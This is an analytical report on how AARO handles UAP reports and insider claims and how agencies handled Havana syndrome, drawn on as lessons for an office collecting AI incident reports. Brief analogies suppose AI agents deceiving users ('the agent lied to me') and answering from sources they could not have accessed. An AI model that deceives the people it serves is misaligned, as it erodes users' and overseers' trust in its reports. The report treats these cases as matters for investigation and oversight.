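It is less clear how AARO chooses between the archive and further analysis. In November 2024 its director, Jon Kosloski, told the Senate Armed Services Committee about three cases under analysis. In one, a police officer saw a black object the size of a car shoot upwards silently. In another, contractors leaving a government site saw a metallic cylinder as big as an airliner, which vanished after 15 to 20 seconds. As he described them, both cases rest on what witnesses saw, and by the published definition they could have gone into the archive.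 AARO may have chosen to analyse them because the accounts were so strange or because of the witnesses' standing. That may be a sensible use of scarce time, but nobody can check whether AARO applies its rule evenly until the rule is published.

### Old reports and a new tool

In fiscal 2025 AARO resolved 256 cases from earlier years, more than twice as many as it resolved from the new reports. Its analysts used new satellite-modelling software that year to attribute 238 reports to satellite flaring. Only 44 of these seem to come from that year's reports, so about 194 were probably older.

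Perhaps few of those older cases came from the archive. When the year began, 174 cases were already awaiting closure, and AARO finished them by November 2024. If it counted them among the 256, at most 82 of the older cases came from elsewhere, and the software mainly confirmed explanations that analysts had already proposed. Kosloski did tell the committee about one clear success, which he said was the only example he knew of. A group of archived sightings of lights turned out to be several people watching flares from Starlink satellites.

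Even one such group is a reason to keep reports that nobody can explain yet. Archived reports cost little to store, and the missing evidence can come from another source, in this case satellite orbits that other people had recorded for other purposes. But analysts can look up an orbit only if the original report includes the time, the place and the direction of the light.

For an AI office, the equivalent details would be the time, the model version and the version of the software around the model. When a developer later finds a bug like the one Dwyer suspected, staff could search old reports for sessions that ran on the faulty version, but they could not match a report containing only "the agent lied to me."

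A new explanation that accounts for many reports can also be applied to reports it doesn't fit. In one case from 2024, an airline pilot reported white flashing lights but gave no altitude or speed and had no images. AARO attributed the lights to Starlink because a launch had occurred about an hour earlier and the satellites' path crossed that part of the sky. That is good evidence specific to the case. But with thousands of satellites in orbit, some lights will match a flare by coincidence, and AARO gives no error rate for its software. AARO could estimate one by rerunning the same reports with the dates shifted by a few days. If most of them still matched, a match by itself would mean little, and analysts would have to rely more on the description of the light.

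### Reports cluster where the sensors are

Most UAP reports come from between 15,000 and 25,000 feet, and Kosloski told the committee that most of the sensors are at those altitudes too. Reports also cluster around military sites and areas where US forces operate. AARO calls this *collection bias*, meaning that the pattern in the reports partly reflects where there were people and instruments to observe.

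Forces over the East Asian seas sent in 100 reports in fiscal 2024, compared with 57 from the Middle East. Nobody can tell which region had more strange objects unless they know how many hours aircraft spent over each with their cameras running. Similarly, an AI developer that logs its coding agents closely and its chatbots loosely will find more incidents among the coding agents, even if the chatbots are less reliable.

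The share of reports that placed objects above 45,000 feet fell from 27% to 4% in a single year. AARO explains that a batch of FAA reports about high-altitude lights had skewed the earlier figure. Pilots tended to estimate that these lights were at 45,000 to 60,000 feet, although many were satellites far above the atmosphere. The Debrief, a news site that follows the subject closely, described AARO's explanation differently, reporting that AARO credited the fall to its progress in identifying flares.

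Part of the fall may also come from a change in what AARO counted. Its 2025 altitude chart covers only airborne objects, while the 2024 chart extended to the edge of space. Adding the 44 space reports back to the 2025 figures would put roughly 17% of that year's reports above 45,000 feet. The drop would then be much smaller, and it would not necessarily reflect a change in what was in the sky.

The totals are also hard to compare. The 757 reports of fiscal 2024 included everything the FAA had received since 2021, a backlog that The Black Vault also notes. The total fell to 319 the next year, and just over half of that drop came from reports of events before the reporting period, which fell from 272 to 35. Reports of events within the period also fell, from about 37 a month to 24. There may have been fewer odd things to see, witnesses may have become less willing to report, or pilots may have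 learned to recognise Starlink satellites.

The number of reports is a poor measure of the number of events. One of the 319 reports, from the Navy, described about 100 airborne objects and two boats, probably uncrewed, off the coast of Virginia. The total also leaves out 50 reports of objects near nuclear sites, because the agencies that sent them had identified the objects as drones.

### "All resolved cases were prosaic"

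There is no good reason to doubt AARO's statement that every case it resolved was ordinary, but we can infer very little from it about the unresolved cases. As Kosloski said at the hearing, "We can only resolve things that we understand." If three of the 319 reports described a phenomenon unknown to science, analysts would have nothing to match them with, so all three would be in the archive or still under analysis. Every resolved case would therefore be ordinary whether or not AARO had received such reports.

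The statement is more informative about foreign aircraft, because analysts would recognise at least some of them. None of the resolved cases pointed to an advanced foreign capability.

AARO also uses "resolved" a little more loosely than this report. Kosloski presented a 2018 video as resolved in which an object appears to fly through the plume of hot gas above Mount Etna. After modelling the scene and consulting a volcanologist, analysts concluded that the object was 170 metres away from the plume. That removes the reason for thinking the object extraordinary but doesn't identify it. An AI office might similarly show that an agent never had access to the files it seemed to have read, without finding out where its answer came from. It could label such a case "no longer anomalous, cause unknown".

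Outside scientists have since tested one unresolved case. In September 2026 the Pentagon released an infrared video of six objects over the Middle East, which the aircraft's crew had estimated were flying at 480 mph. The sighting dates from July 2025, so it is not among the 319. Haqq-Misra and colleagues measured each object's brightness frame by frame. The six objects flickered out of step with one another, each at a rate between 7.1 and 7.9 times a second, which is within the range of birds' wingbeats. The team then added artificial dots of constant brightness to the video and compressed it again. The dots barely flickered, which ruled out video compression as the cause of the objects' flicker.

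The group's speed also had an ordinary explanation. The scientists used an island in the opening shot for scale and calculated that the group seemed to cross the sea at 665 mph. A nearly stationary object at about three-quarters of the aircraft's height would seem to move that fast as the aircraft flew towards it. At that height, each object would be no more than about 0.3 metres across. The team concluded that they were probably a small flock of birds, but noted that the sensor data the Pentagon had blacked out could still disprove this. They found similar flickering in 27 objects in twelve other released videos.

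This is some of the best evidence that unresolved cases can have ordinary causes. AARO had noted in 2024 that birds often appear as flickering objects on this kind of video, so the clue was already in the footage, but somebody had to measure it. This complicates AARO's explanation for its archive, because some of the archived cases may need analysis as much as data. By February 2026 the archive held about 1,000 of more than 2,000 cases, a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2026).

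AARO can fairly reply that it keeps these cases open and does not call them ordinary. Its *Presidential UAP Transparency Initiative*, the collection that includes the bird video, describes every case as unresolved and invites outside analysis. AARO also published its calculations for "Go Fast" so that anyone could check them. At the hearing, Kosloski volunteered that AARO does not believe every object is "a bird, a balloon, or a UAV" and that some are very anomalous.

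Critics complain, with some justification, that the figures came out more than a year after the cut-off date and contain little detail about individual cases. For example, AARO states that it received no reports indicating a flight safety concern, yet two reports described electronic interference near an aircraft in flight. AARO has not decided whether UAP caused the interference, and it doesn't explain why this was not a safety concern in the meantime. But The Debrief goes too far in suggesting that reports "continue to defy straightforward explanation". That may be true of a few of the cases under analysis, but most of the others lack the data needed to test an explanation.

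Even a supporter of the office can confuse its categories. The headline of *Gillibrand Statement On Release Of FY2025 AARO Report* (2026), from the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, lists 114 reports as explained and 205 as unresolved, but the 205 include two duplicates and three cases for which analysts had already recommended an explanation. Publishing all five outcomes together makes such mistakes easier to correct.

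### Getting pilots to report

For years, the FAA's instructions to air traffic controllers directed people who wanted to report a UFO to outside collection centres. FAA's *Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena (UAP) Reports* (2025) changed this from 26 October 2025. Control facilities must now pass any sighting by a pilot or controller to a national security desk. They report five things if available:

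- the reporting aircraft's call sign, or the fact that a controller saw the object
- the position of the aircraft or controller, and the aircraft's altitude and direction
- where the object was in relation to them
- what it looked like and how it moved
- whether it appeared on radar

The FAA has since written the rule into its standing orders. The rule removes the controller's discretion, so a sceptical supervisor can no longer ignore a report. But the pilot still has to report first, and the call sign makes the aircraft easy to trace, so a pilot who fears losing a medical certificate has no more protection than before.

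The notice also suggests that facilities refer other people to AARO's website. But the form on its *Submit A Report* page is for insiders with knowledge of government UAP programs, and AARO asks people not to use it to report sightings. Kosloski had hoped to open a public channel in mid-2025, but in early 2026 a Pentagon spokesperson told The Debrief that there was nothing to announce (*All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office Hosts Private Workshop with Civilian Researchers*).

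In August 2025 AARO sponsored a two-day workshop on witness accounts for 40 researchers and officials. One exercise was to improve an imaginary online form that had already collected 1,000 reports. According to the white paper, *2025 UAP Workshop*, participants wanted witnesses to start by telling the story in their own words. Software could then suggest entries for the date, place and shape, which the witnesses would confirm or correct. The form should ask how large an object looked, which witnesses can see, before asking how large or distant it was, which they have to guess. It should also ask how they made the guess, and let them decline to answer so that they don't invent an answer.

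The pilots who placed satellites at 60,000 feet and the crew who estimated 480 mph show why this matters. An AI reporting form could follow the same order, asking users what they typed and what appeared on the screen before asking whether the system deceived them.

Participants also thought that triage should weigh how credible, detailed and well corroborated a report is, while guarding against bias in favor of pilots and police officers. They wanted to keep even low-quality reports for later study. The recommendations are sensible, but they came from discussion, and the workshop did not test whether the new form produces more accurate accounts than the old one.

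There is little evidence that stigma has fallen, and the workshop suggests that it persists. Organisers let people wear name tags with only a first name and no employer, and they kept the event off the internet beforehand. DefenseScoop reported on it only after AARO had put the white paper online in February 2026 (*Pentagon’s AARO quietly held an invite-only workshop to help shape the future*, 2026). The white paper still lists stigma among pilots as a reason reports arrive late or incomplete.

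The number of reports does not help much either. The FAA passed on 392 reports for about three years up to mid-2024, or roughly 11 a month. In the following year it supplied 21% of AARO's reports, or between five and six a month. The fall could be due to more stigma, or to pilots becoming familiar with satellite flares, which would be good news. The figures also stop in May 2025, before the workshop and the FAA's new rule, so they cannot show whether either helped.

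AARO has also been slow to tell witnesses what became of their reports. Kosloski admitted to the committee that the office had no good way to do so, though it was building a system to send automatic updates. AARO could not easily tell from its caseload whether the updates made pilots trust it more. An anonymous survey would test this more directly by asking pilots whether they had seen something they could not identify and whether they had reported it.

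## Secret records and insiders' claims about UFO programs

Some people contact AARO to claim that the government is hiding UFO programs, including ones that study crashed alien craft, rather than to report a sighting. Many have held security clearances and signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), so they could face prosecution for telling the public what they know. An office would also need access to secret records to check their claims.

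### Who may hear a secret

In December 2022 Congress required the Pentagon to run a secure channel through which insiders can disclose UAP events and programs to staff with the right clearances. Under the U.S. Code, NDAs don't apply to these disclosures, and making one doesn't break any law on revealing information. The information stays classified, however, and the provision doesn't protect a witness who repeats it to a journalist.

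A witness starts with a form on AARO's website. Staff may use the personal details on it only to arrange an interview, which can take place in a secure facility. If the disclosure concerns a secret program that nobody has clearly reported to the defence or intelligence committees of Congress, the Secretary of Defense must tell those committees within 72 hours. Managers may not punish the witness, for instance by revoking a clearance.

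A recipient with clearance can also check an insider's account against secret records. AARO's *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement* (2024), a history ordered by Congress, describes an interviewee who had seen a craft behave strangely at a military facility. AARO matched the time, place and description to tests of a highly secret aircraft. An office without clearance would have found no match and left the case open.

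The drawback is that investigators with clearance work for the government the witnesses accuse, and they can't publish the details that settled the case. A regulator that wanted to hear from AI company staff bound by NDAs would face the same trade-off.

### Seven interviews from 262 contacts

In the year to May 2025, 262 people used the form. AARO judged 255 of them out of scope and asked seven (2.7%) for an interview. It gives priority to current or former officials, contractors and service members who claim first-hand knowledge of a government UAP program, so a report can be out of scope without being false. AARO has no public channel for sightings, and many of the 255 may have used this form to report them, but AARO publishes no breakdown that would confirm this.

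The preference for first-hand knowledge saves time but may cause AARO to miss useful leads. For its history, AARO interviewed about 30 people and concluded that none had first-hand knowledge of the alleged programs. Yet some of them led it to KONA BLUE, a real proposal for a secret UFO program. AARO would have missed this proposal if it had strictly required first-hand knowledge.

An inspector general could check the filter by rereading the rejected contacts without seeing AARO's decisions. A random sample would not be enough. If the reviewer checked 60 of the 255 and found no mistakes, as many as ten of the rest could still have been wrongly rejected (at 95% confidence), which is more people than AARO accepted. Reading all 255 at twenty minutes each would take about two working weeks.

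The inspector general could also submit invented accounts that meet the rules and count how many lead to an interview request. AARO could publish what became of the seven. If all of them had the knowledge they claimed, interviewing more people would probably be worthwhile.

### Grusch's complaint

David Grusch, the best-known insider, took his claims elsewhere. He was an intelligence officer for 14 years and served on the Pentagon's UAP task force, a predecessor of AARO. In *Opening Statement*, Grusch (2023) told a House subcommittee that he had learned through his work of a decades-long program to retrieve and reverse-engineer crashed UAP, and that he could not get access to it. He reported this to his superiors and to several inspectors general.

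He testified under oath, but about "the facts as I have been told them". He said he had spent four years trying to corroborate them and that some of his sources had shown him photographs and documents. He would not publicly name the people with first-hand knowledge but said he had given their names to the intelligence committees and the inspector general, Good Morning America reported.

Grusch claimed that officials had concealed information from Congress and that this information concerned recovered craft. The intelligence community's inspector general found the first claim "urgent and credible". According to a statement from Grusch's former lawyers, printed by The Debrief, the complaint did not go into the specifics of the classified information, and the firm took no position on them. The finding is a good reason for Congress to ask for the records, but it is not an official endorsement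 of the story about alien craft.

AARO never got David Grusch's account for its history. AARO's memo *All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office Invitations to Interview Mr. David Grusch* (2024) records several unsuccessful invitations, made directly and through intermediaries. The Black Vault's *DOD Releases “Verbal Legal Advisement” Given to UFO Whistleblower David Grusch* describes AARO's legal advice to witnesses, which confirms that NDAs don't stop them from speaking in an official interview. But a witness who distrusts the office may still decline an interview.

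Grusch also said he had suffered retaliation. Emails released by the Department of Defense refer to an investigation into reprisals against him, and to a complaint of unauthorised disclosure that someone in the Air Force had filed a month before the hearing. Fortune (2023) reported that Sean Kirkpatrick, then AARO's director, called the hearing insulting to his staff, many of whom had themselves joined with "not unreasonable anxieties about the career risks".

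### What AARO found, and what its critics found

AARO found no evidence that the government or any company had ever held alien technology. It concluded that its interviewees had described programs that did not exist, real secret programs unrelated to alien technology, or a single intelligence program. Officials had added UAP reverse-engineering to that program's mission in 2021 without good reason. The program never recovered anything, and officials later shut it down. AARO said the oversight offices for secret programs had given it full access.

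AARO's evidence varied in strength. A laboratory analysed a piece of metal supposedly from a crashed spacecraft and found an ordinary alloy, mostly magnesium, which is strong evidence about that sample. AARO also relied on denials from a former CIA official and from company executives whom interviewees had named. These are much weaker evidence, because people hiding a program would also deny it.

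Supporters of a cancelled Pentagon UFO project asked the Department of Homeland Security to set up KONA BLUE, a secret program to study alien craft they assumed the government had. The department refused, but interviewees later described KONA BLUE to AARO as a working program that hid "non-human biologics". AARO calls this *circular reporting*, in which a small group repeats a claim until it seems to come from many sources. In The Black Vault's copy of its statement, AARO added that most of the people involved had acted without malice.

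An intake office can avoid treating repeated stories as independent evidence by recording where each witness heard the story and counting the original sources. For example, ten reports of a deceptive AI agent that all rely on the same screenshot are one piece of evidence.

The Debrief's *The Pentagon's New UAP Report is Seriously Flawed* alleges hundreds of errors in AARO's historical report. For example, AARO dated Kenneth Arnold's sighting a day too early. It also listed the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon missions among programs that had probably caused UFO reports, without explaining how. These mistakes are careless but have little bearing on whether the government holds alien craft. Overlooking half of Blue Book's files would matter more. The Debrief raises this possibility because AARO cited 65,778 pages and a public website holds 129,658, but it doesn't show that AARO missed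 any.

The most serious criticism concerns deception. The law required AARO to itemise any efforts by intelligence agencies to hide information about UAP or manipulate public opinion. AARO described the Air Force's 1949 publicity campaign and mentioned that Hynek and Ruppelt had felt pressure to debunk, so The Debrief exaggerates when it says that AARO left the subject out entirely. But AARO put the two men's complaints under the heading "Perceived Deception", even though it had reason to know that some of the deception was real.

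### False stories from inside the military

The Wall Street Journal's *The Pentagon Disinformation That Fueled America’s UFO Mythology* (2025) draws on interviews with two dozen officials, scientists and contractors. It reports that in the 1980s an Air Force colonel gave doctored photographs of flying saucers to the owner of a bar near Area 51, a secret test site in Nevada. The colonel admitted to Pentagon investigators in 2023 that he had done it to protect the stealth fighters being developed there; the military preferred that local people who saw one think it was alien.

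The Journal also describes a hazing ritual. For decades, some new commanders of highly secret Air Force programs received a picture of a flying saucer and a briefing on "Yankee Blue", a supposed effort to copy its antigravity technology. Their superiors told them never to mention it, and many never learned that the program was fake. An official told the Director of National Intelligence that the hazing had involved "hundreds and hundreds of people", and the defense secretary's office reportedly ordered an end to it in spring 2023.

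Parts of this account are uncertain. Requests for the order and for the Director's briefing papers turned up nothing, according to The Black Vault's *Pentagon Denies Existence of “Yankee Blue” Memo Reported by Wall Street Journal* (2025). Those searches may have missed the records, or the Journal's sources may have been wrong about them. The core of the story is better supported, because a Pentagon spokeswoman confirmed on the record that AARO had found fake classified materials about extraterrestrials.

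The Journal's explanation of a third episode has weaker support. In 1967, ten nuclear missiles overseen by Robert Salas, an Air Force officer in Montana, shut down after guards reported a glowing object above the gate. The Journal attributes this to a secret test with a generator that simulated the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, which would explain both the glow and the shutdown. But the documents reproduced in the article date from 1973 and 1978, so they don't show that such a device was in Montana in 1967.

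These findings cast doubt on the statement in AARO's history that it had found no evidence of any "authentic" UAP-related NDA, or of threats of death or violence against people who disclosed UAP information. AARO noted that ordinary secrecy agreements mention the death penalty for espionage. According to the Journal, however, one former officer had told AARO's investigators that the people who briefed him on an alien project warned him of prison or execution. The claim about NDAs may still be accurate because it covers only "authentic" ones, but the claim about threats is hard to reconcile with the officer's account. Some witnesses may have correctly remembered what their superiors told them, even though the superiors were lying.

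### What a denial is worth

An official denial is useful evidence only if officials would be less likely to deny a true claim than a false one. Suppose that they always deny false claims, and let *d* be the chance that they would also deny a true one. Someone who starts out thinking a claim 10% likely should, after a denial, think its probability is

$$\frac{0.1d}{0.1d + 0.9}$$

The denial lowers the probability to 1.1% if *d* is 10%, but only to 8.2% if *d* is 80%. Each exposed deception gives the public a reason to assume a higher *d*, including for later offices that had no part in it.

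But the Air Force's deception also weakens the case for hidden alien craft. Because its officers planted the belief in alien technology, an insider's sincere testimony, backed by an official-looking document, is no longer strong evidence of a real program. Official denials are weaker evidence now too, so AARO would do better to publish the fake materials than to issue another denial. The materials could explain why honest people believed the story. The Pentagon promised to cover them in a second volume in 2025, but that volume had not appeared when Public wrote about the matter in 2026.

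AI offices could create a small version of this problem if they test their triage with invented incidents. They should label each one in the permanent record and tell staff about it afterwards. Otherwise somebody may later find the file and cite the incident as real.

### Publishing files that nobody has explained

In February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to find and release their UFO files. The resulting program, the Presidential Unsealing and Reporting System for UAP Encounters (PURSUE), began on 8 May with 162 photos, videos and documents (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Releases UFO Files for Americans to Decide What’s Real*, 2026). An eighth batch followed on 20 November (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Publishes Eighth Release of Declassified UFO Files on WAR.GOV/UFO*, 2026). The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, said it had checked every file for security but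 that many had "not yet been analyzed", and that the public could make up its own mind.

The bird video is the best argument for releasing files early. Outside scientists could study it only because the Pentagon released it before explaining it. About half of AARO's cases are in its archive, and many of them could stay secret permanently if the Pentagon releases only the cases it has explained.

Raw release has drawbacks too. The sighting cases in the collection are all unresolved, so visitors see a very unrepresentative sample. AFR 200-2 created the opposite bias by letting bases discuss only the cases they had explained. thadvb points out in *Disclosure Pending* that some of the "never-before-seen" files were already public. AARO, for example, had released the KONA BLUE papers in 2024.

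Releasing raw files still seems better than withholding them indefinitely, because outsiders can correct misreadings of public files. A short note with each file would remove much of the harm. It could list the explanations analysts had tested, the data they lacked and the reason for each redaction. The eighth batch includes something similar, a slide of AARO's preliminary analysis of a 2023 radar event, which *Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* (David, 2026) reproduces.

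Congress has considered other arrangements. In 2024, Garcia's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–36* proposed an independent board of nine citizens to review the records. A proposal before the House Rules Committee (July 2026) would create an indexed collection at the National Archives, including records that officials had postponed disclosing. Such an index would at least let the public know how much remains secret.

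AI developers have less reason to publish raw files. A session log may contain a working attack, so it would be safer to publish a summary and show the full log only to vetted investigators.

### Three reasons for secrecy

Officials may keep a UFO record secret to protect sensors and methods (anything that would show an adversary what the US can detect or do), to protect the person who made the report, or to avoid embarrassment. The official label on a document rarely shows whether officials were protecting sensors and methods or avoiding embarrassment. The table gives the reason the evidence best supports in each episode.

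| What stayed secret | Best-supported reason |
|---|---|
| Interviewees' names in AARO's history | Protecting the people who reported. AARO replaced the names with random numbers. |
| The names and program details that Grusch withheld in public | Protecting his sources and obeying secrecy law. Outsiders cannot check whether the details deserve protection. |
| The stealth fighters behind the doctored photographs | Protecting methods. This justified hiding the aircraft, but not necessarily lying about aliens. |
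| The missile tests in Montana | Protecting methods, if the Journal's explanation is right. A leak would have exposed a weakness in the US deterrent. |
| The fake briefings missing from AARO's history | Mainly embarrassment. The Journal reports that the Air Force feared for careers as well as programs, while the Pentagon said the inquiry was unfinished. |
| Blacked-out data in the PURSUE videos | Probably protecting sensors, though outsiders cannot verify this. |

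The need to protect sensors can also be used to excuse overly broad secrecy rules. Guidance from 2020, quoted by The Debrief, classified the times and places of UAP sightings. These details can reveal where a sensor was, but a blanket rule also covers sightings that wouldn't reveal this. Gallaudet (2024), a former head of the US weather and oceans agency, told Congress that secrecy could take priority over even urgent flight-safety problems.

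One way to tell why a record is secret is to check whether an independent reviewer with clearance may see it. Such a review would not normally expose sensors or witnesses, so a refusal suggests another motive. The fake briefings partly pass this test, because AARO told lawmakers about them in private but left them out of the public history.

An AI office should treat each reason for secrecy differently. It can withhold the details of a software flaw until the developer has fixed it, and keep a reporter's name confidential for as long as the reporter wants. It shouldn't delay publishing a report because it would embarrass the developer.

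## Havana syndrome and the withdrawn intelligence assessments

The officials who reported Havana syndrome were ill and needed treatment, sick leave and sometimes compensation, whereas a pilot who reports a strange light may want only an explanation. Many of the officials had to request this help from an agency that was also investigating their reports.

### From one embassy to 96 countries

In late 2016, staff at the US embassy in Havana began reporting headaches, dizziness, ringing in the ears and difficulty thinking. Many had first heard a loud grating noise and felt pressure in their ears from one direction. The pressure lasted about 30 seconds or until they moved away, according to *Investigating the Intelligence Community's Conclusions on Anomalous Health Incidents* (Crawford, 2024), an interim report for a House intelligence subcommittee. People nearby sometimes heard nothing.

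The first doctors to examine these patients saw signs like those of a traumatic brain injury. The CIA had little intelligence about the events and adopted a foreign attack as its working explanation, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Review of CIA’s Efforts to Provide Facilitated Medical Care and Benefits* (2025). Congress also described the events as attacks in the HAVANA Act, a 2021 law to compensate "Victims Afflicted by Neurological Attacks".

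That year the CIA and the State Department urged employees worldwide to report any symptoms that might fit. Reports surged, many of them sent only as a precaution, according to Lillis, Herb and Atwood's *Dozens of CIA officers accuse intel agency of soft-pedaling*. By March 2023 investigators had reviewed about 1,500 cases in 96 countries, Fortune (2023) reported. More than 1,400 federal officials have reported symptoms, according to CBS News' *Lawmakers allege federal agencies downplayed medical symptoms of "Havana syndrome"*. These totals are hard to interpret because, as the Senate committee found, a case was never clearly defined.

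The agencies had asked for these reports, unlike the unsolicited flood that the Robertson Panel had worried about. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, acknowledged this in ODNI's *DNI Statement on the Intelligence Community Assessment on AHIs* (2023): "Officers did exactly what we asked them to do".

A call like this can find more real cases but make each report less informative. Suppose, in an invented example, that 10 of the first 100 reports had an unusual external cause, and that a worldwide call raised the total to 1,500, of which 15 were real. If triage flags 90% of real cases and 5% of the others, it would have flagged 9 real cases and 4 or 5 false ones before the call, so about 67% of flagged reports would have been real. After the call, it would flag 13 or 14 real cases and about 74 false ones, so about 15% would be real.

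The wider pool of reports also changed how investigators reasoned about the cause. A CIA officer told Lillis and colleagues that the number of reports, their scattered locations and the lack of likely culprits nearby supported the conclusion that no foreign actor was responsible. This is a fair argument against a single global campaign, but it is little help in explaining the first cluster in Havana, because the agencies' own call for reports had produced the scatter. An office that asks for reports should mark the responses and analyse them separately.

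### What the agencies concluded in 2023

In January 2022 the CIA reported that ordinary causes could explain most cases, leaving about two dozen unexplained. The following month, a panel of scientific experts working for the intelligence agencies found that pulsed electromagnetic energy could plausibly explain the core features of the cases, although there were gaps in the evidence. The panel also found that psychological and social factors alone could not explain those features.

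Seven agencies then contributed to the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* (2023). Five judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible, and two judged it "unlikely", with low confidence. They had three kinds of evidence:

- **Intelligence.** Investigators looked for suspicious people near the sites and for patterns among those affected, but could not link an adversary to any case. In some key cases they had comprehensive information about the location. Officials also said that some hostile governments had seemed confused by the allegations and suspected an American plot.
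- **Weapons.** The agencies found no credible evidence that an adversary had a device that was causing the symptoms. The two dissenters considered radio-frequency energy a plausible cause.
- **Medicine.** Critics had found flaws in the early studies that suggested brain injuries, and preliminary data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) showed no consistent pattern of injury.

The first two kinds of evidence consist mostly of searches that found nothing, so their strength depends on how likely investigators were to find something. The formula for official denials applies here too, with *d* now the chance that a search would find nothing even if an adversary was responsible. Much of the disagreement between the agencies was about *d*. One agency found the lack of evidence less compelling because US intelligence had failed to detect some adversaries' activities.

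The agencies also pointed to illnesses, existing conditions and environmental factors that "plausibly can explain many" of the reports. Officials' examples included faulty air conditioning and electromagnetic waves from a computer mouse, according to WSVN, but a plausible explanation does not resolve a case. Canada, whose staff in Havana had reported similar symptoms, also concluded that ordinary illness and the environment were probably important factors in many of those cases, Global News reported.

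### Two agencies shift

The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025) kept the majority's conclusion, but two agencies moved.

| Question | March 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Was a foreign actor responsible? | Five "very unlikely", two "unlikely" | Five "very unlikely". One saw a "roughly even chance" that a novel weapon had harmed a small group. One saw the same chance that such a weapon existed, but thought its use unlikely. |
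| Does intelligence about foreign actors point to them? | Five "very unlikely", one "unlikely", one abstained | The same |
| Could a weapon be the cause? | Five thought it "very unlikely" that a deliberate mechanism caused the symptoms, two "unlikely" | Five thought it "very unlikely" that a foreign actor had the capability, one "likely", one "roughly even" |
| Do patients share a set of injuries? | Medical evidence pointed away from an adversary. One agency had low confidence, one abstained. | No consistent injuries. One abstained. |

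Only one of the two dissenting agencies went as far as putting the chance that a foreign actor was causing the problems at roughly even, though the Washington Times (2026) later reported that both had.

The two agencies changed their assessments because of new reporting that foreign research on directed energy (radio waves or similar beams used as weapons) was making progress. Such progress makes an attack more feasible, but it isn't evidence that a weapon was near any of the people who fell ill. All the agencies agreed that they had no compelling intelligence tying a foreign actor to a specific event, but that they could not rule out a small number of attacks because they hadn't been able to examine every location.

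In 2024 The Insider, *Der Spiegel* and *60 Minutes* made a more specific accusation, suggesting that Russian military intelligence might be responsible. The leader of the team from The Insider and *Der Spiegel* told the House Homeland Security Committee (2024) that existing illness or psychosomatic symptoms could not explain at least 68 incidents. His team had compared the times and places of the incidents with the known movements of suspects. Some matches would occur by chance. If a suspect happened to be in the right city on 5% of the dates, about three of the 68 incidents would match. The team could estimate the number of chance matches by shifting the dates and counting again, as AARO could with its satellite matches.

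### What the medical studies can show

Researchers at the universities of Miami and Pennsylvania found symptoms and test results suggesting brain injury. The Pennsylvania team also reported that affected officials' brain scans differed from those of healthy people. The NIH then ran a larger program to address criticisms of this work. According to The Cipher Brief, its results, published in March 2024, showed that the symptoms were real but that patients had no signs of brain trauma. The patients also did about as well as the comparison group on most tests of hearing, balance, thinking and vision.

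This is good evidence against a brain injury shared by most of the people who reported, but much weaker evidence against one limited to a small subgroup. Suppose an injury lowers a test score by one standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a person's score and the average. If every patient had the injury, a study with about 16 patients and 16 healthy people would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in averages. If only one patient in ten had it, the average would fall by a tenth as much. For the same chance of detecting the difference, the study would need about a hundred times as many people, or about 1,570 in each group, which is more than the number of officials known to have reported symptoms.

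Looking directly for a subgroup takes fewer people, and the unpublished part of the Pennsylvania research found that one subset accounted for all the differences between the groups. The Senate committee highlights two possible leads in the NIH data. The first is that 28% of patients had persistent postural-perceptual dizziness, a lasting unsteadiness, compared with one person in the comparison group. An acute upset of the balance system often triggers this condition, and the lead researcher told the committee's staff that it "could be consistent" with directed energy. But an ordinary inner-ear illness could also trigger it, so the finding does little to distinguish between the two explanations.

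The second lead is much weaker. A quarter of patients had cataracts and nobody in the comparison group reported any, but no eye doctor had examined the comparison group. The study also did not establish whether the patients' cataracts had appeared before or after their incidents.

The NIH suspended the study in August 2024, partly because participants complained that the CIA had coerced them into joining. Some people told the Senate committee they believed they had to take part to get care. Coercion could affect who took part and make people guarded in interviews, though it would not change what a brain scan shows. Coercion is a serious ethical failure even if every measurement was accurate, and it gave patients a good reason to avoid the next study.

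### How the verdict affected care

The CIA arranged medical care for nearly 100 incidents, many of them during the pandemic, and the Senate committee credited it for this. But the CIA had based access to care largely on the idea that an enemy had attacked its staff, and it began to cut back on care when its analysts came to doubt that idea.

It suspended a benefits program for domestic cases in late 2021, and by January 2022 it had stopped offering medical tests before and after incidents. In March it suspended changes that had helped people who fell ill overseas. These cuts all came about a year or more before the agencies issued the 2023 assessment.

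The clearest effect was on workers' compensation. The Labor Department required evidence that a reported incident had taken place, but considered this requirement met if the employer did not dispute the claim. Many agencies stayed silent, but the CIA commented on every claim after the Havana group's and did not confirm the facts of any of them. By the end of 2023, 21% of CIA applicants had won compensation, compared with 67% of those from other agencies. The cases may have differed in other ways, but the committee attributed the gap to the CIA's handling of claims. Approvals rose after the Labor Department began examining the CIA's decisions more closely.

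The CIA was also inconsistent. It often approved people for its own Expanded Care Program based on the same incidents it would not confirm to the Labor Department. Some staff then used these approvals to appeal their compensation denials.

Many people told the committee that they distrusted the CIA. Some feared it would search their medical records for an old condition to blame, and some believed that reporting had hurt their careers. Doctors at every treatment centre said the stress of not being believed was affecting recovery. The committee warned that stigma could discourage future reports, but did not measure the effect. Reports began to fall around October 2021, before most of the cutbacks, so distrust over the cutbacks is unlikely to have started the decline.

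The committee relied mainly on testimony and cautioned that the people it interviewed might not be typical. In a statement quoted by VOA, a CIA spokesperson replied that the agency's commitment to care "has never wavered". When the 2023 assessment came out, PBS NewsHour (2023) reported that access to care did not depend on it. That may have been the policy, but the committee found that at the CIA, unlike at many other agencies, counterintelligence analysts had a say in decisions about care and benefits.

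Crawford's House investigation, which included 48 interviews, also found damaged trust. Some whistleblowers feared retaliation, and some injured officers were paying for complex treatment themselves. Going further than the Senate committee, he said he was convinced that a foreign adversary was behind some cases. He said the stronger evidence was secret, and part of his public argument is weak. People who pass a security check can still get inner-ear disease, but he reasoned that because agencies had screened these employees carefully, their illnesses must have more than medical, environmental or social causes. Agencies also withhold records for many reasons, but he took their reluctance to hand them over as a sign that they were hiding something.

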